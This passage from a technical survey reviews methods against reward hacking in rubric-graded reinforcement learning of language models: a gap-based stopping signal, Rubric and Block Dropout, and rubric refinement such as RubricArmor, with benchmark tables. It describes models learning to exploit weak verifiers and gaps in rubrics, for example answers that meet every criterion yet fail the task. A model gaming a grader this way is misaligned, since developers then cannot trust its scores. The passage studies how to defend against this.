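Suppose a typical token has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it. The gap is then ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to about −0.04. It approaches zero as the model learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it.

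Those answers make a good target. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt. This is about twice the best score that training with the weak verifier achieved without the rubric in the prompt.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The practical gain was small. For three sizes of model trained with the weak verifier, the checkpoint at the gap's peak scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the panel's best score, while the checkpoint with the highest verifier score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

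The signal cannot reveal gaps in the rubric because its target is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the signal kept improving to the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weak verifier but changes the rubric at every step. It removes a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, before calculating the reward. It scores all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the comparison within the group stays fair.

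Dropout adds noise to the reward but does not change, on average, which answers score higher. If each criterion is kept with probability 1 − f, an answer's expected lead over its group is 1 − f times its lead on the full rubric, and GRPO's rescaling largely removes that factor. The noise is greatest for leads that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion is dropped with probability one half, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though they present it as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

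They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the models on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows the average score from this stronger judge over steps 400–600. The last column shows the highest score the model without dropout reached at any point.

| Model and field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Peak without dropout |
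|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout helped in most cases, especially with the larger model in science. It barely changed the peak scores, so it mainly slowed the decline that followed. In every row, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average with dropout. But finding that peak required the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token as the verifier.

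Dropout needs no extra judge calls, and it hardly affected the reward on the full training rubric. But in a test with the 8B model in medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers in a group scored lower still, at 27.0, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

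Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording once, before training, and removes each group as a whole, so the shared requirement disappears about half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of model and field.

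The largest of those gains, for the 4B model in medicine, is doubtful. This is the only case in which the researchers ran each kind of dropout twice. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and then 23.1, while Block Dropout scored 25.1 and then 25.9. The reported gain of 2.8 compares the later runs, but in the earlier runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 higher. Its score of 23.1 is also no better than the 23.2 without any dropout. Identical runs differed by as much as 3 points, so the medical gains could easily be chance. The 8B science gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance.

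Both methods mainly address wrong verdicts. If no criterion in the full rubric covers false claims or padding, a random subset of the criteria won't cover them either.

### Improving the criteria themselves

Researchers have tried to fill gaps in the rubric with better criteria, both before and during training. In 2025 Rezaei and colleagues proposed *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, which compares the model's current answers with reference answers and turns the differences into new criteria. Like the changing rubrics of DR Tulu, this can catch a bad habit soon after it appears, but it requires extra model calls throughout training.

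*Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, refines the rubric before training, based on what separates one very good answer from another. Training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answers, so a rubric that cannot distinguish between them guides it poorly. But good answers may not contain the faults that a model would later learn to exploit.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those faults directly. Their method, RubricArmor, uses one language model to write an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the task. For example, a rubric on the capital of France may check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second judge, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the method keeps the revision only if the faulty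 answer loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

The rubrics were tested on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and accuracy was the share of pairs in which that answer scored higher. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt, 74.0% for those from *Chasing the Tail*, and 77.1% for those from RubricArmor. It was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing an actual answer. The improvement did not come from longer rubrics, which on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average.

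The researchers then trained three models on 2,000 user requests with each kind of rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained models' answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Model | Before training | One-attempt rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
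| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor ranked first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks. It requires several rounds of model calls for every rubric, but a developer runs these only once, before training. If the second judge mistakes a valid answer for a faulty one, that mistake can end up in the rubric.

Even the one-attempt rubrics improved all three models here, according to a judge that had no rubric. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, however, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The experiments differed in subject and in the judges' instructions, but the length of training may matter more. Each model in the RubricArmor tests received about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 requests in batches of 128). The medical runs lasted more than 400 steps, and with the weak verifier the HealthBench score began to fall only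 after step 200. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. A stronger test would be to train models on repaired rubrics for several hundred steps and then have judges without a rubric assess whether the answers were still improving.
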